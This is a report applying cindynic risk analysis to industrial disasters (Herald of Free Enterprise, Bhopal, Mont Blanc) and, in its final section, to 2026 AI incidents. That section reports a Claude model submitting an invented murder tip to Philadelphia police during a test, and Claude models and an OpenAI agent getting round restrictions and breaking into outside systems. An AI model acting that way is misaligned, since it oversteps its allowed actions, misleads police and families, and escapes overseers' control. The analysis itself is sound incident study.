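Responsibility is *diluted* when several people could prevent an accident and each has reason to think doing so is someone else's job. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987 with its bow doors open. The crewman whose job was to close them was asleep in his cabin. His superior was near the doors but did not think closing them was part of his own job. An officer thought he had seen the crewman on his way to close them, and the captain assumed the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. The ship capsized within minutes and 193 people died.

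Adding people to such a chain may make it weaker, because each of them can rely on the others. At an AI developer, for example, a release may need the agreement of a research team, a product team, a safety team and a committee. These four approvals offer little protection if each party assumes that another has read the test results.

### The four managerial deficits

*No learning from experience* means that an organisation has no working system for recording incidents and changing its practices in response. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at the company that supplied both reactors asked for new instructions to operators, but the plants had still not received them when the accident happened.

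Kervern places learning from experience across two of his five dimensions, data and models. The supplier had the data from Davis-Besse, but the operators' model of what a high water level meant did not change in time. A company can therefore keep an excellent incident log and still have this deficit. Bourrier thought France as a whole had it in 2003. President Carter set up an independent commission after Three Mile Island, but the French authorities set up nothing similar after AZF.

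*No cindynic procedure* is the weakest item on the list. Read literally, it means that an organisation has a deficit if it does not use cindynics. Every organisation involved in an accident before December 1987 had this deficit, because the method did not exist. Almost every organisation has it today, whether it is safe or not, so it cannot help to explain why some of them have accidents. The item also serves the commercial interests of cindynic consultants, who will find this deficit at any new client and can be hired to correct it.

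A more useful reading is that the organisation has no set procedure for finding dangers before they cause harm. At the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, engineers removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Their only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor, and nobody properly calculated the forces on the pipe. The pipe gave way two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. A routine check of modifications would have given them a chance to find the fault. Any competent method would do, so the word "cindynic" adds nothing to this reading.

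The deficit Lannoy calls *insufficient knowledge* amounts in practice to a lack of training. In the Deepwater Horizon accident, he singles out a failure to understand the physics. On the day of the explosion, the crew tested the seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure inside the well. The pressure in the drill pipe kept building back up, which meant the well was leaking. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. Neither BP nor Transocean, which owned the rig, had formally trained them to interpret the test.

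Lannoy's wording is better because training helps only if somebody already has the knowledge. An experienced petroleum engineer could have taught the crew to read their gauges. An AI developer's safety team may be unable to explain a model's behaviour because nobody can yet, and training will not fix that. The developer can still be at fault if it releases the model as though it understood that behaviour.

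*No crisis preparation* means people will have to improvise when something goes wrong. Thirty-nine people died in a fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel in 1999. Bourrier reports that the French and Italian operators did not talk to each other, ran their entrances independently and had never held a joint rescue exercise. A written plan is not enough. BP had one for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, but it listed walruses, which do not live there, among the animals to protect, and it named a wildlife expert who had been dead for years.

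The tunnel case also shows how much the ten deficits overlap. An analyst could class Bourrier's three facts under failure to communicate, self-centredness and crisis preparation respectively, or class all three under any one of these. Two analysts could therefore count different numbers of deficits from the same evidence, and an organisation with a count of seven is not necessarily worse than one with a count of four.

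### Signs an auditor could look for

The table gives one observable sign of each deficit at an AI developer. The signs are original to this report, not drawn from the cindynic literature, and nobody has tested them on a company. Each sign could have an innocent cause, so the last column suggests what an auditor should rule out.

| Deficit | Sign at an AI developer | Innocent explanation to rule out |
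|---|---|---|
| Belief in infallibility | No release document names a test result that would have stopped the launch | A separate policy contains the criteria |
| Oversimplification | One score decides whether a model is safe enough, and the file does not list what the test leaves out | The score is only a first filter |
| Self-centredness | Outside researchers who report a danger get no substantive reply | The company already knew of the danger and had fixed it |
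| Failure to communicate | Testers' written doubts are missing from the summary that executives read | The testers settled their doubts first |
| Production before safety | When work fell behind, managers shortened the safety tests and kept the launch date | Other tests already covered the same dangers |
| Diluted responsibility | Employees questioned separately name different people who can stop a deployment | Several people really do have that power |
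| No learning from experience | The same type of incident happens twice, and nobody changed a test or a rule in between | The second came before a fix was possible |
| No cindynic procedure | Nobody can describe how the company looks for dangers among its teams, customers and suppliers | The company does this under another name |
| Insufficient knowledge | The people who run a monitoring system cannot say what it would miss | A specialist elsewhere in the company can |
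| No crisis preparation | The company has never rehearsed withdrawing a model from its customers | It has withdrawn one for real |

Checking for most of these signs requires access to the organisation. An outsider can read published release documents and ask researchers whether anyone replied to them, but only an insider can compare a tester's notes with the executive summary. Asking employees who can stop a deployment is probably the most useful check for the effort, because it takes an afternoon, but it works only if they have not agreed on an answer beforehand.

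There is some precedent for applying the list to an organisation that is still operating. Francoeur (2019), in *Prévention et atténuation des crises à partir de l'attribution de sens*, studied how a large urban public body picked up or missed early warnings in six cases, ranging from leaking gas pipes to a fire at a port where ammonium nitrate might have exploded. Although sympathetic to cindynics, he needed three categories of obstacle besides the ten deficits: organisational dysfunctions, rationalisations and gaps. *Cindyniques, la science du danger* also applies the deficits to a project rather than an accident, the making of cloth masks at home during the Covid-19 pandemic.

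### What English-language safety science already had

Most of the list will be familiar to anyone who has read three English-language authors: Barry Turner, James Reason and Diane Vaughan.

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Turner argued that a disaster has an incubation period, in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about danger accumulate without anyone noticing or connecting them. He worked from public inquiries, including the one into Aberfan, and found common features such as rigid beliefs, disregard of warnings from outsiders, information that did not reach the people who needed it, and a habit of playing down danger as it emerged. These match two of the four cultural deficits, self-centredness and failure to communicate, almost exactly, and the other two, belief in infallibility and oversimplification, fairly well. Turner described them some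 years before cindynics existed. Christophe Roux-Dufort, a management professor at Université Laval in Quebec, similarly traces crises to accumulating weaknesses and to managers' ignorance of them.

Reason's latent conditions cover most of the remaining deficits. These are dormant weaknesses, which he likened to pathogens. Designers or managers create them, and they do no harm until they combine with an operator's mistake or another trigger. With colleagues, Reason developed a diagnostic method for the oil company Shell that sorts such weaknesses into eleven types, such as incompatible goals, poor communication, unclear responsibilities, inadequate training and weak defences, including those for escape and rescue. These types cover production before safety, diluted responsibility, insufficient knowledge and much of crisis preparation. They also include physical matters such as design and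 maintenance, which the ten deficits leave out. Reason made learning from incidents part of what he called a safety culture.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Vaughan described what she called the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. Each time, the engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each judgement became a precedent for the next. They were mostly following the rules. Laroche, reviewing the book in *L'ingénieur, le manager et l'astronaute*, sums it up as the story of people who, by working together, built ways of seeing that blinded them to the consequences of their actions. Vaughan's account includes two of the ten deficits, production before safety and failure to communicate.

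Her main idea, however, has no equivalent on the list, because normalisation is a process and the ten deficits describe a state. An auditor who visited NASA in 1985 could have found trained staff, named managers and a procedure for reviewing every anomaly, yet missed that the reviewers were accepting increasing amounts of damage. To notice this, the auditor would have had to compare reviews from several years. Cindynics allows for such a comparison, since a situation covers a period of time, but the list does not prompt anyone to make it.

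The absence of a cindynic procedure, at least when read literally, is the only item without a parallel in Turner, Reason or Vaughan. The list is still useful, because its ten items fit on a page and a safety manager who will never read Turner can go through them in a meeting. Bourrier argued in 2003 that using existing ways of analysing organisations was more urgent than formalising new theories, and the list is easier to defend as a tool for doing this than as a discovery. Guarnieri reports that critics of cindynics complained of its many invented words and weak theoretical foundations, but an auditor doesn't need to know the vocabulary or the theory to ask who can stop a launch.

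Bourrier's article also points to a limitation that is harder to fix. She suggests that almost all major accidents now involve acute coordination problems between organisations, as at Mont Blanc, and that these problems are inherent in any use of subcontractors. An analyst could have checked the French and Italian operators separately against the ten deficits, and each might have had a rescue plan that looked adequate for its own half of the tunnel. The analyst would have had to compare the two plans to see that they did not fit together.

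## Comparing actors on five dimensions

An analyst would have had to set out the French and Italian rescue plans for the Mont Blanc tunnel in the same form to see that they did not fit together. Cindynics has a standard form for this, a five-row grid that the analyst fills in once for each actor.

### The five dimensions

*Data* covers the facts and what the actor knows of them. *Models* are the representations the actor uses to understand the situation and act in it. *Goals* concern what the actor exists to do. *The Usefulness of Cindynics Tools*, a chapter of the English edition of Planchette's book, phrases these three as questions for the analyst. Guarnieri lists laws, standards and codes among the *rules*. *Values* are what the actor puts first when it cannot have everything.

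The table fills in the grid for two actors from the invented case of the AI assistant that sorts patients' messages.

| Dimension | Question | Developer | Surgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What does the actor know? | Results of tests on messages in fluent English | Complaints from their own patients |
| Models | How does the actor think the situation works? | A nurse rereads every routine message | The assistant has made rereading unnecessary |
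| Goals | What is the actor trying to achieve? | Renewed contracts | Savings in staff time |
| Rules | What must the actor do, and what may it do? | A product manager may waive a failed test | Staff answer routine messages within a week |
| Values | What does the actor put first? | Being early with new technology | Equal treatment of patients |

The two actors differ in every row, but most of these differences are harmless. In almost any sale, for example, the seller wants a contract and the buyer wants something else. The difference in the models row is dangerous because each side relies on a check that the other is not making. The grid doesn't show which differences matter, so the analyst has to judge.

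Kervern also calls the first dimension "memory", a useful reminder that a fact can remain in an organisation's files after everyone who understood it has left. Values are the hardest row to fill in, because people tend to describe their own flatteringly. An actor's mission statement is probably weaker evidence of its values than what it gave up the last time two of them conflicted. Guarnieri likens the grid to the "onion" model of the management scholar Ian Mitroff, in which an organisation's plans and structures form the outer layers and its beliefs lie nearer the core.

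### Learning from experience, and authority

Kervern singles out two pairs of dimensions. One is data and models, which learning from experience depended on in the Three Mile Island case. In the surgery case, learning can fail because the complaints never reach the developer, or because the developer blames them on careless users and keeps its old model despite the new data.

He places authority on values and rules together. He does not explain why, but a plausible reading is that a rule has authority over people when it expresses something they care about. At Chernobyl, the operators treated meeting deadlines as a point of honour but attached no comparable value to the safety rules. Conversely, a nurse who cares about patients but has no rule to cite may find it hard to insist on rereading messages when the practice manager wants the savings.

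Five dimensions make ten possible pairs, and neither of Kervern's two pairs includes goals. This omission is odd because putting production before safety, one of the ten systemic deficits, is a conflict between goals and rules. *Cindyniques, la science du danger* reports that members of the working group at the Institut pour la maîtrise des risques (IMdR) saw an advantage in the grid because an organisation can use it to test whether its own five dimensions are consistent. A full test would take ten comparisons per actor. The publisher's description of Planchette's book lists "disjunctions", "degenerations" and "blockages" alongside deficits and dissonances, without defining them. "Disjunction" would be a good name for a mismatch between two dimensions of the same actor.

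### From interviews to two tables

After the interviews and the reading, analysts do a content analysis: they break the material into short statements and sort them by actor and dimension. The IMdR group borrowed its technique from grounded theory, a method of social research that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. Researchers who use it build a theory from the material they collect instead of testing a hypothesis they started with. The group went through its material several times, and its description of the situation became more complete each time.

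Grounded theory fits cindynics only partly, because grounded theorists are supposed to let their categories emerge from the material, while a cindynic analyst starts with five. The content of each category can still emerge from the material, but sorting it takes judgement. A nurse who says "I never reread the routine ones, that's why we bought it" reveals a model, a working rule and a goal in one sentence, so two analysts may classify it differently.

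Once the grids are complete, the analyst compares each cell with a benchmark, such as a law, a contract, the practice of a similar organisation, or the actor's own manual. The results go into a table with one row per actor and one column per dimension. A second table records the dissonances between actors, with one row per pair. It helps to include the evidence for every entry, because the decision-maker will want to know whether a finding rests on a signed document or on one remark in an interview.

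With *n* actors there are 5*n* cells to describe. Counting pairs as in the surgery case gives 5*n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons between them.

| Actors | Cells to describe | Comparisons between actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 225 |

With more than three actors, there are more comparisons than cells. Ten actors require 225 comparisons, which take 37 and a half hours at ten minutes each. To save time, it is safer to skip a pair only if neither actor relies on the other than to skip every pair that has no contact. Skipping pairs without contact would have excluded the French and Italian operators at Mont Blanc, who did not talk to each other.

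Researchers can also count the analyst as an actor, with goals and values that affect what the study finds. In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, researchers call an approach "second-order" when it includes the observer. Adding the analyst to a study of four actors raises the number of comparisons from 30 to 50. Searches up to December 2026 found no publication on "second-order" cindynics, or on "relativized" cindynics as a separate theory, though either may exist. *The Usefulness of Cindynics Tools* uses "relativized" to describe the ordinary grid, which adapts Mugur-Schächter's "method of relativized conceptualization".

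### The employees and the company at Bhopal

The IMdR group tried the procedure on the Bhopal disaster. In 1969 the American company Union Carbide set up a plant in Bhopal to make the insecticide Sevin. From 1980 the plant also made one of Sevin's ingredients, methyl isocyanate (MIC), which until then had come in by lorry or rail, according to ARIA's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), a file in the French government's database of industrial accidents. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of MIC and set off a violent reaction. About 40 tonnes of gas escaped over the city, and thousands of people died.

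By then the plant was in decline. It had never produced the 5,000 tons of pesticide a year it was designed for, and falling demand in the early 1980s made it unprofitable. *Examples of Approaches* recounts that managers cut the workforce and replaced trained staff with less competent employees. Meanwhile, the population of greater Bhopal had roughly tripled in twenty years, to about 700,000, and people looking for work had settled up to the factory gates. When the gas escaped, the plant had been shut for a month except for maintenance.

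*Bhopal Study*, an appendix to the English edition, sets out four earlier analyses of the accident by other researchers. Jeanne and Roger Kasperson traced a single chain of causes, Grenouillet and colleagues drew a tree with several branches, Pauchant and Mitroff treated the plant as a system, and Le Coze and colleagues used a series of filters. The IMdR group's own work on the case reinforced its members' practice of looking for standing weaknesses before looking for the trigger.

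This order of work suits Bhopal particularly well, because people still disagree about the trigger. Union Carbide maintains that an employee deliberately put water into the tank, while others believe it came from the washing of nearby pipes. An analyst can describe how vulnerable the plant was without settling the dispute. The answer still matters for choosing a remedy, since a barrier in the pipework would stop washing water but not a determined saboteur.

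*Cindyniques, la science du danger* describes how the group drew up one grid for the employees and another for Union Carbide India, the subsidiary that ran the plant, and compared them on each of the five dimensions for the years 1980 to 1984. The table below is a reconstruction of such a comparison from the public record of the accident, and its entries are not the group's own.

| Dimension | Employees | Union Carbide India | Dissonance |
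|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A leak of phosgene, another toxic gas, killed a colleague in December 1981, and later leaks injured others | Inspectors from the American parent company reported serious hazards in 1982 | One side knew the leaks at first hand, the other through reports |
| Models | Small leaks are normal, or else they are warnings of a disaster | An idle plant needs fewer people and less protection | Whether the plant became safer as production fell |
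| Goals | Keep their jobs and stay unhurt | Reduce the losses | The savings came partly from staffing and training |
| Rules | Follow the supervisor's instructions | The manual requires refrigerated storage for MIC | From June 1984 the refrigeration was off, so instructions and manual conflicted |
| Values | The safety of the crew, judging by the union's protests | Economy, judging by what managers cut | What to give up first when money is short |

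The models row is the most important. Managers cut staff and protection as production fell, as though danger depended on output. But the danger came from the stored MIC, and the tanks still held tonnes of it while the plant stood idle. Shutting off the refrigeration counts as a deficit as well as a dissonance, because it can be judged against the company's own manual.

The employees' column also shows a problem with treating a group as one actor. Some workers had got used to the leaks, while others campaigned against them. The trained staff who left probably differed more from their replacements, at least in what they knew about MIC, than either group did from its managers.

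In his preface to the book, Lannoy lists belief in infallibility and failure to learn from experience among the deficits the group found. He also notes that the study mentions no models of how toxic gas disperses. This is a serious gap, because the people who most needed such a model lived outside the gates, and the comparison covers only two actors and leaves them out.

The American parent company is missing from it too. Union Carbide presented its own MIC plant in the United States as a model of safety and displayed the motto "safety first" there. According to *More Information About Bhopal*, the US Environmental Protection Agency found 67 MIC leaks at that plant between January 1980 and the end of 1984. In September 1984 an internal report on the plant warned that a runaway reaction could occur in the MIC storage tanks, but nobody sent the report to Bhopal. Amnesty International (2014)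 adds that the parent company had known of safety problems at Bhopal for several years and kept storing MIC there in enormous quantities.

The parent company therefore had a warning that its subsidiary lacked. An analyst who compared only the employees with Union Carbide India could not have found this. Adding the parent, the neighbours and the state government makes five actors and 50 comparisons, up from five comparisons between the original two.

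### Propensity

Kervern wanted to combine the two tables into a single idea of how close a situation is to an accident. He borrowed the concept of propensity from Karl Popper, who introduced it in the 1950s to explain what it means for a single event to have a probability. According to Popper, a loaded die's tendency to land on one face belongs to the whole set-up, including the throw and the pull of gravity, because the loading would have less effect in weaker gravity. Kervern likewise attributes danger to the whole situation and not to a part of it.

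*The Usefulness of the Cindynics Approach and Method* defines propensity as "an inherent tendency to change", which may lead to a good or bad outcome. Practitioners therefore try to stop the situation from drifting unnoticed towards a bad outcome, as well as to prevent a particular accident or limit its damage.

Written in symbols, Kervern's function gives a situation *S* with deficits *d*₁ to *d*ₖ and dissonances *δ*₁ to *δ*ₘ the propensity

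*P*(*S*) = *f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ₖ, *δ*₁, …, *δ*ₘ)

His 2005 paper does not specify *f* and refers readers to his book *Éléments fondamentaux des cindyniques* (1995) for the concepts. A quarter of a century after that book, Lannoy still writes that the method has to move towards quantification, so a usable formula probably did not exist by then.

Without a form for *f*, even a ranking of two situations can be arbitrary. Suppose one factory has five deficits and one dissonance, and another has two deficits and three dissonances. Adding the counts gives 6 and 5, which makes the first factory more dangerous, but multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which makes the second more dangerous. The founders' comparison with infection suggests multiplication, because weaknesses are worse in combination. But the product is zero when there are no dissonances, so a chemical plant whose staff all shared the same mistaken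 belief would count as perfectly safe.

Without units, a missing signature and a missing fire door each count as one. Kervern also does not say what period the propensity covers, although almost any situation will produce an accident if it lasts long enough.

Popper's own concept would settle some of this. His propensities are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1, and a physicist can estimate them by repeating the set-up many times. But nobody can repeat the conditions at Bhopal in 1984 to estimate how likely the disaster was. Cindynicists also complain about charts of probability and severity, which is awkward because they built their central concept on a theory of probability. One solution is to treat deficits and dissonances as factors that affect the probability of an accident. Cindynics would then help explain the chart's probability axis rather than replace the chart.

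An analyst can sometimes tell that propensity has risen without a formula. If a later description of a situation contains every deficit in the earlier one and some new ones, and nothing else has changed, then propensity has risen under any function that increases with deficits. This would be true of a plant that lost its trained staff and then its refrigeration. But if managers had repaired some valves in the same period, the analyst would need the missing formula to weigh the repairs against the losses.

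Kervern also says that as deficits and dissonances accumulate and propensity rises, the people inside become uneasy and say things like "we're heading for a wall". An analyst should take such remarks seriously in interviews. Their absence is poor evidence of safety, though, since by Kervern's account the captain of the *Titanic* was not uneasy.

### When a dissonance helps

So far *f* has increased with every dissonance, but Kervern also thought that disagreement could be useful. His example is systemic family therapy, in which the therapist works on the relations within a family rather than on one troubled member. If a father and daughter describe the same quarrel differently, the therapist can use the differences between their accounts, and each may learn how the other sees the quarrel.

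The psychology behind the term explains why removing a dissonance can be dangerous. Festinger found that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they do, and that they try to reduce the conflict. They may change what they do, but they may also explain the conflict away, and groups can do the same. If the workers at Bhopal who feared the leaks had come to accept their managers' view of the leaks, the table would have shown one fewer dissonance and the plant would have been more dangerous. A company that set its managers a target of fewer dissonances would encourage this kind of agreement.

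Open disagreement is not enough to prevent a disaster either. After the death in 1981 the union at Bhopal protested, and in 1982 a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published warnings that the plant could destroy the city. The managers almost certainly knew that people disagreed with them, but those people had no authority to order a repair or stop production, and the safety rules lacked authority in Kervern's sense of the word. It would therefore make sense to extend the published method by adding two columns to the dissonance table, one for whether both actors know about the disagreement and one for who has the power to settle it.

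### Threats and conflicts

After the attacks of September 2001, cindynicists began to apply their concepts to threats. Unlike a typical industrial accident, a threat involves somebody who wants the harm. Kervern starts by asking who or what is under threat, and takes the phrase "the homeland is in danger" as his example. He describes a collective target like this using three of the five dimensions (values, rules and goals) and treats anything that would negate them as a threat.

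Kervern then compares a group's defences with an immune system, since the group must tell friend from enemy as the body must tell its own tissue from foreign matter. The comparison is risky because an organisation can mistake an internal critic for an enemy, as a body with an autoimmune disease attacks its own tissue, and silence someone who was trying to warn it. Kervern sees a related danger in patriotism. When people put the danger to their country above any danger to themselves, they may accept their own deaths, and he holds that the same fervour produces violence.

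Deliberate threats also change what an analyst should do with a dissonance. The developer and the surgeries could correct their misunderstanding about rereading by talking, because both want patients to get the right answer. An attacker and a target understand each other well enough but disagree about goals, and if the target explains where its defences are weak, the danger increases. Interviews are also less reliable because both sides have reasons to mislead the analyst, who may have to work from documents and past behaviour.

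Many conflicts fall between these extremes. Two neighbouring towns in a dispute over a dam may want incompatible things from the river and also have different figures for its flow. The dissonance table would separate their disagreement about data, which a joint measurement could settle, from their disagreement about goals, which they would have to negotiate. Planchette's publisher says the book offers new perspectives on several fields, including conflict resolution. *Cindyniques, la science du danger* describes the work on conflict as still in development, and none of its worked studies is about a conflict.

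*Perspectives*, another chapter of the English edition, records the criticism that cindynics is only a tool for learning from past accidents. The wider scope would help to answer this criticism. The method spread for a time through courses at French universities and engineering schools and then declined. Since 2012 the IMdR and the Institut Méditerranéen des Cindyniques have been reviving it. But the Mediterranean institute gives priority to crisis management and to firms' vulnerability to wildfire, where the danger usually has no goals or values to put in a grid.

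## A worked analysis of two AI incidents

A wildfire has no goals or values to put in a grid, but it is less clear whether an AI model does. Two incidents in 2026 raise the question. In June an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser) broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

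Apparently no cindynicist has analysed either incident, so the tables below are new. They are based on company statements, news reports and documents tabled in the Australian parliament, but no interviews. By Kervern's standard, they are a draft for the people involved to correct.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On the evening of 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, opened a page about an unsolved homicide, and filled in and submitted the page's tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described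 no suspect. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

The staff had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything "destructive". ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) that they had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide detective.

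Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude models had got round restrictions on outside websites and servers. It attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip, because nothing had blocked the model. An analyst who adopted this category would look for a barrier that had failed, but the staff had never put one in place.

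### Limits and dates

The study covers four actors. The evaluation staff wrote the instructions and ran the test. Anthropic's leadership decides what the company looks for and discloses. The police operate the site, and the public includes the families of murder victims. The period runs from 18 July to 9 October, with Anthropic's incidents since January as background, and the area is the company's testing system plus one police website. These limits leave out the White House, which Anthropic briefed, and the other government agencies whose sites its models had touched. A study that included those agencies could show whether Philadelphia's experience was typical.

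| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the tip at 11.27 pm | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports that its models got into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests | 12 |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces new monitoring | 44 |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth break-in, dating from January | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip | 72 |
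| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make the case public | 83 |

The two sides give dates for the notification that are a day apart. Bot Mutiny quotes a note in which Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as it had completed its technical review. The company and the police met that day, so both dates may be right if a short notice came before the full account.

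The "two-month delay" that the police complained of lasted 81 days, and for 72 of them nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip. Quicker detection could have saved ten weeks, compared with nine days at most from a quicker phone call.

Detection took so long partly because of the order in which Anthropic searched. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company began in July with the transcripts of cybersecurity tests. It looked first for incidents as severe as the break-ins and only later for milder ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some that involved internet access, so the company widened its search to roughly 481 million. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access.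 Claude reviewed these and found the four known break-ins and nothing else as severe.

Even if the July transcript was in that pool, a search for break-ins could easily have missed it, because a false tip involves no break-in. Starting with the worst cases is sensible, and most companies would probably do the same. But which cases count as the worst depends on who is judging, and a police department might have ranked a false statement about a murder higher than Anthropic did.

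### Checking the ten deficits

In the next table, "shown" means that the published facts establish the deficit. "Suggested" means that the facts fit the deficit but also allow an innocent explanation. A deficit marked "no evidence" may still exist, because an outsider cannot check most of the signs.

| Deficit at Anthropic | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in infallibility | No evidence | The company publishes its failures and concedes that alignment training alone is not yet enough |
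| Oversimplification | Suggested | The search ranked incidents on a scale of severity set by computer break-ins |
| Self-centredness | No evidence | Nobody outside is known to have warned the company about forms |
| Failure to communicate | Suggested | The police heard nine days after the discovery, though the company was completing its review |
| Production before safety | No evidence | Nothing links the design of the test to a deadline or a launch |
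| Diluted responsibility | No evidence | The public accounts leave open who approved the instructions |
| No learning from experience | Shown, up to the July review | The January break-in went unnoticed until August |
| No cindynic procedure | Suggested | The prohibitions left out forms, on a task that could lead to almost any page on the web |
| Insufficient knowledge | Suggested | The company says its view of these cases may change with further analysis |
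| No crisis preparation | No evidence | The company notified the agencies and cut its tests off from the live internet |

The only deficit marked "shown" needs some defence, because Anthropic did record what its models were doing. It kept the transcripts, but for months nobody found the break-in described in one of them, so the record could not change anyone's practice. From July the evidence counts against the deficit, since the company was learning from experience when it ran the search that turned up the tip. An outside analysis like this one is also unfair to companies that search, because a company that had never searched would have had nothing to disclose, and its row in the table would read "no evidence".

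The missing procedure is the most useful finding. The prohibitions show that someone had thought about harm before the test. But apart from the word "destructive", the list covered only accounts, personal data and purchases. It did not cover false statements, which do harm when a reader believes them. If the staff had asked who reads what the model submits, they might have thought of tip lines, complaint forms and emergency services, though this is much easier to see after the event.

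The police deserve the same scrutiny. Officials have not explained why the tip went to spam. The empty contact fields may have been the reason, though this is only a guess, which the police could check quickly. If so, the same filter would discard a tip from a real witness who was afraid to give a name, and the low impact of the incident would be partly due to a fault in the police site.

### The grids and the dissonance table

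| Dimension | Evaluation staff | Company leadership | Police | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The transcript, which perhaps nobody had read | The results of the review, including the tip from 28 September | A tip in the spam records, with no known origin until 7 October | Nothing until 9 October |
| Models | A list of prohibitions makes it safe to test on live sites (inferred) | An incident matters in proportion to the harm that results (inferred) | Tips come from people (inferred) | AI companies' tests stay inside the company (inferred) |
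| Goals | Try out example tasks on ordinary web pages | Find the most severe incidents first | Solve murders | See murders solved |
| Rules | Five prohibitions for the model, none on forms as such | Publish risk reports every three to six months | Technology companies must keep false information away from law enforcement | Tell the police the truth |
| Values | Unknown | Openness about what its models do, by its own account | Victims, families and investigators, by their own account | Unknown |

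The staff's column has the weakest evidence. None of the public accounts quotes anyone who ran the test, so most of the column comes from the instructions, and outsiders cannot see any disagreement between the staff and their managers. Readers can at least compare the leadership's professed openness with its conduct. Anthropic published cases that embarrassed it, which is some evidence of openness. But as Rijo points out, it left out the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed and the share of runs in which incidents occurred.

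Five of the 30 comparisons between the four actors need an answer and are listed below. The last two columns are the additions suggested earlier for the dissonance table.

| Actors | Dimension | Dissonance | Do both sides know? | Who can settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and police | Values | Whether an incident with almost no effect can still be serious | Since October | Neither side alone |
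| Leadership and police | Rules | How soon a company must detect an incident and tell the site's operator | Since October | Both together, or a legislature |
| Evaluation staff and police | Models | Whether a form on a random page is test material or a line to detectives | Not before October | Evaluation staff |
| Leadership and public | Data | How often models do such things | Yes | Anthropic, by publishing counts |
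| Police and public | Data | Which murder the tip was about | Yes | The police |

The central dissonance is between the company and the police. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the delay "unacceptable". Both can be right, and the two sides hardly disagree on the facts. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police themselves found the tip in the spam records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. The police also saw no sign of a breach.

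The police and Anthropic disagree about what makes an incident serious. In their statement, the police spoke of "real victims, grieving families" and said that the lack of a breach did not make it less serious for an AI system to present something it had invented as a witness's knowledge. On this view, a false statement about a murder is a wrong even if nobody acts on it. Anthropic's phrase describes what happened afterwards, which depended on a spam folder.

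The quarrel over the delay is partly about rules, and that part is easier to settle. The police named no deadline that Anthropic had missed. If the two had agreed that a company must tell a site's operator within three days of discovering an incident, the police would have heard by day 75 instead of day 81. They would surely still have been angry, because they objected to how long Anthropic took to detect the tip as well as how long it took to report it. A useful rule would also have to limit the time for detection, and meeting that limit would take the company far more work than making a call.

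The police should also explain why they haven't disclosed which murder the tip concerned. Relatives of anyone listed on the site may wonder whether it was their case. The police may have told the victim's family privately, and they may have a good reason for withholding the name from the public.

### Is the model equipment or an actor?

So far the model has no column. The rule suggested earlier for setting a study's limits is to include everyone whose behaviour an included actor relies on for safety. The evaluation staff relied on Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what counted as "destructive", which is a reason to include the model. But the rule was meant for people, and it doesn't settle whether models should be included too.

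There is a good case for calling the model equipment, although the word "destructive" makes it harder to predict than ordinary equipment. If the model is equipment, the staff gave a machine incomplete instructions and it did something they had failed to exclude. This explanation is short, fits the facts, and leaves the fault with people who can do something about it. But an engineer can look up the pressure at which a valve opens or shuts, and there is no such reference for how a model will apply a vague word to a new page.

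Giving the model its own grid adds four pairs to compare and changes one of the findings. If the model is equipment, the gap in the instructions is a deficit of the evaluation staff, and the obvious remedy is to add forms to the list. If the model is an actor, there is also a dissonance on the rules dimension, because the staff presumably meant to forbid anything that could hurt other people and the model's behaviour did not match that intent. The remedy is then to test how the model applies broad prohibitions to unfamiliar cases, which is better because nobody can write a list that covers every page on the web.

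The grid for the model might look like this:

| Dimension | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A page that named a street and described no suspect | The page itself |
| Models | Unknown until someone repeats the test under changed conditions | None yet |
| Goals | The assigned task: invent and perform example tasks | The instructions |
| Rules | The same five prohibitions | The instructions |
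| Values | Left blank | None |

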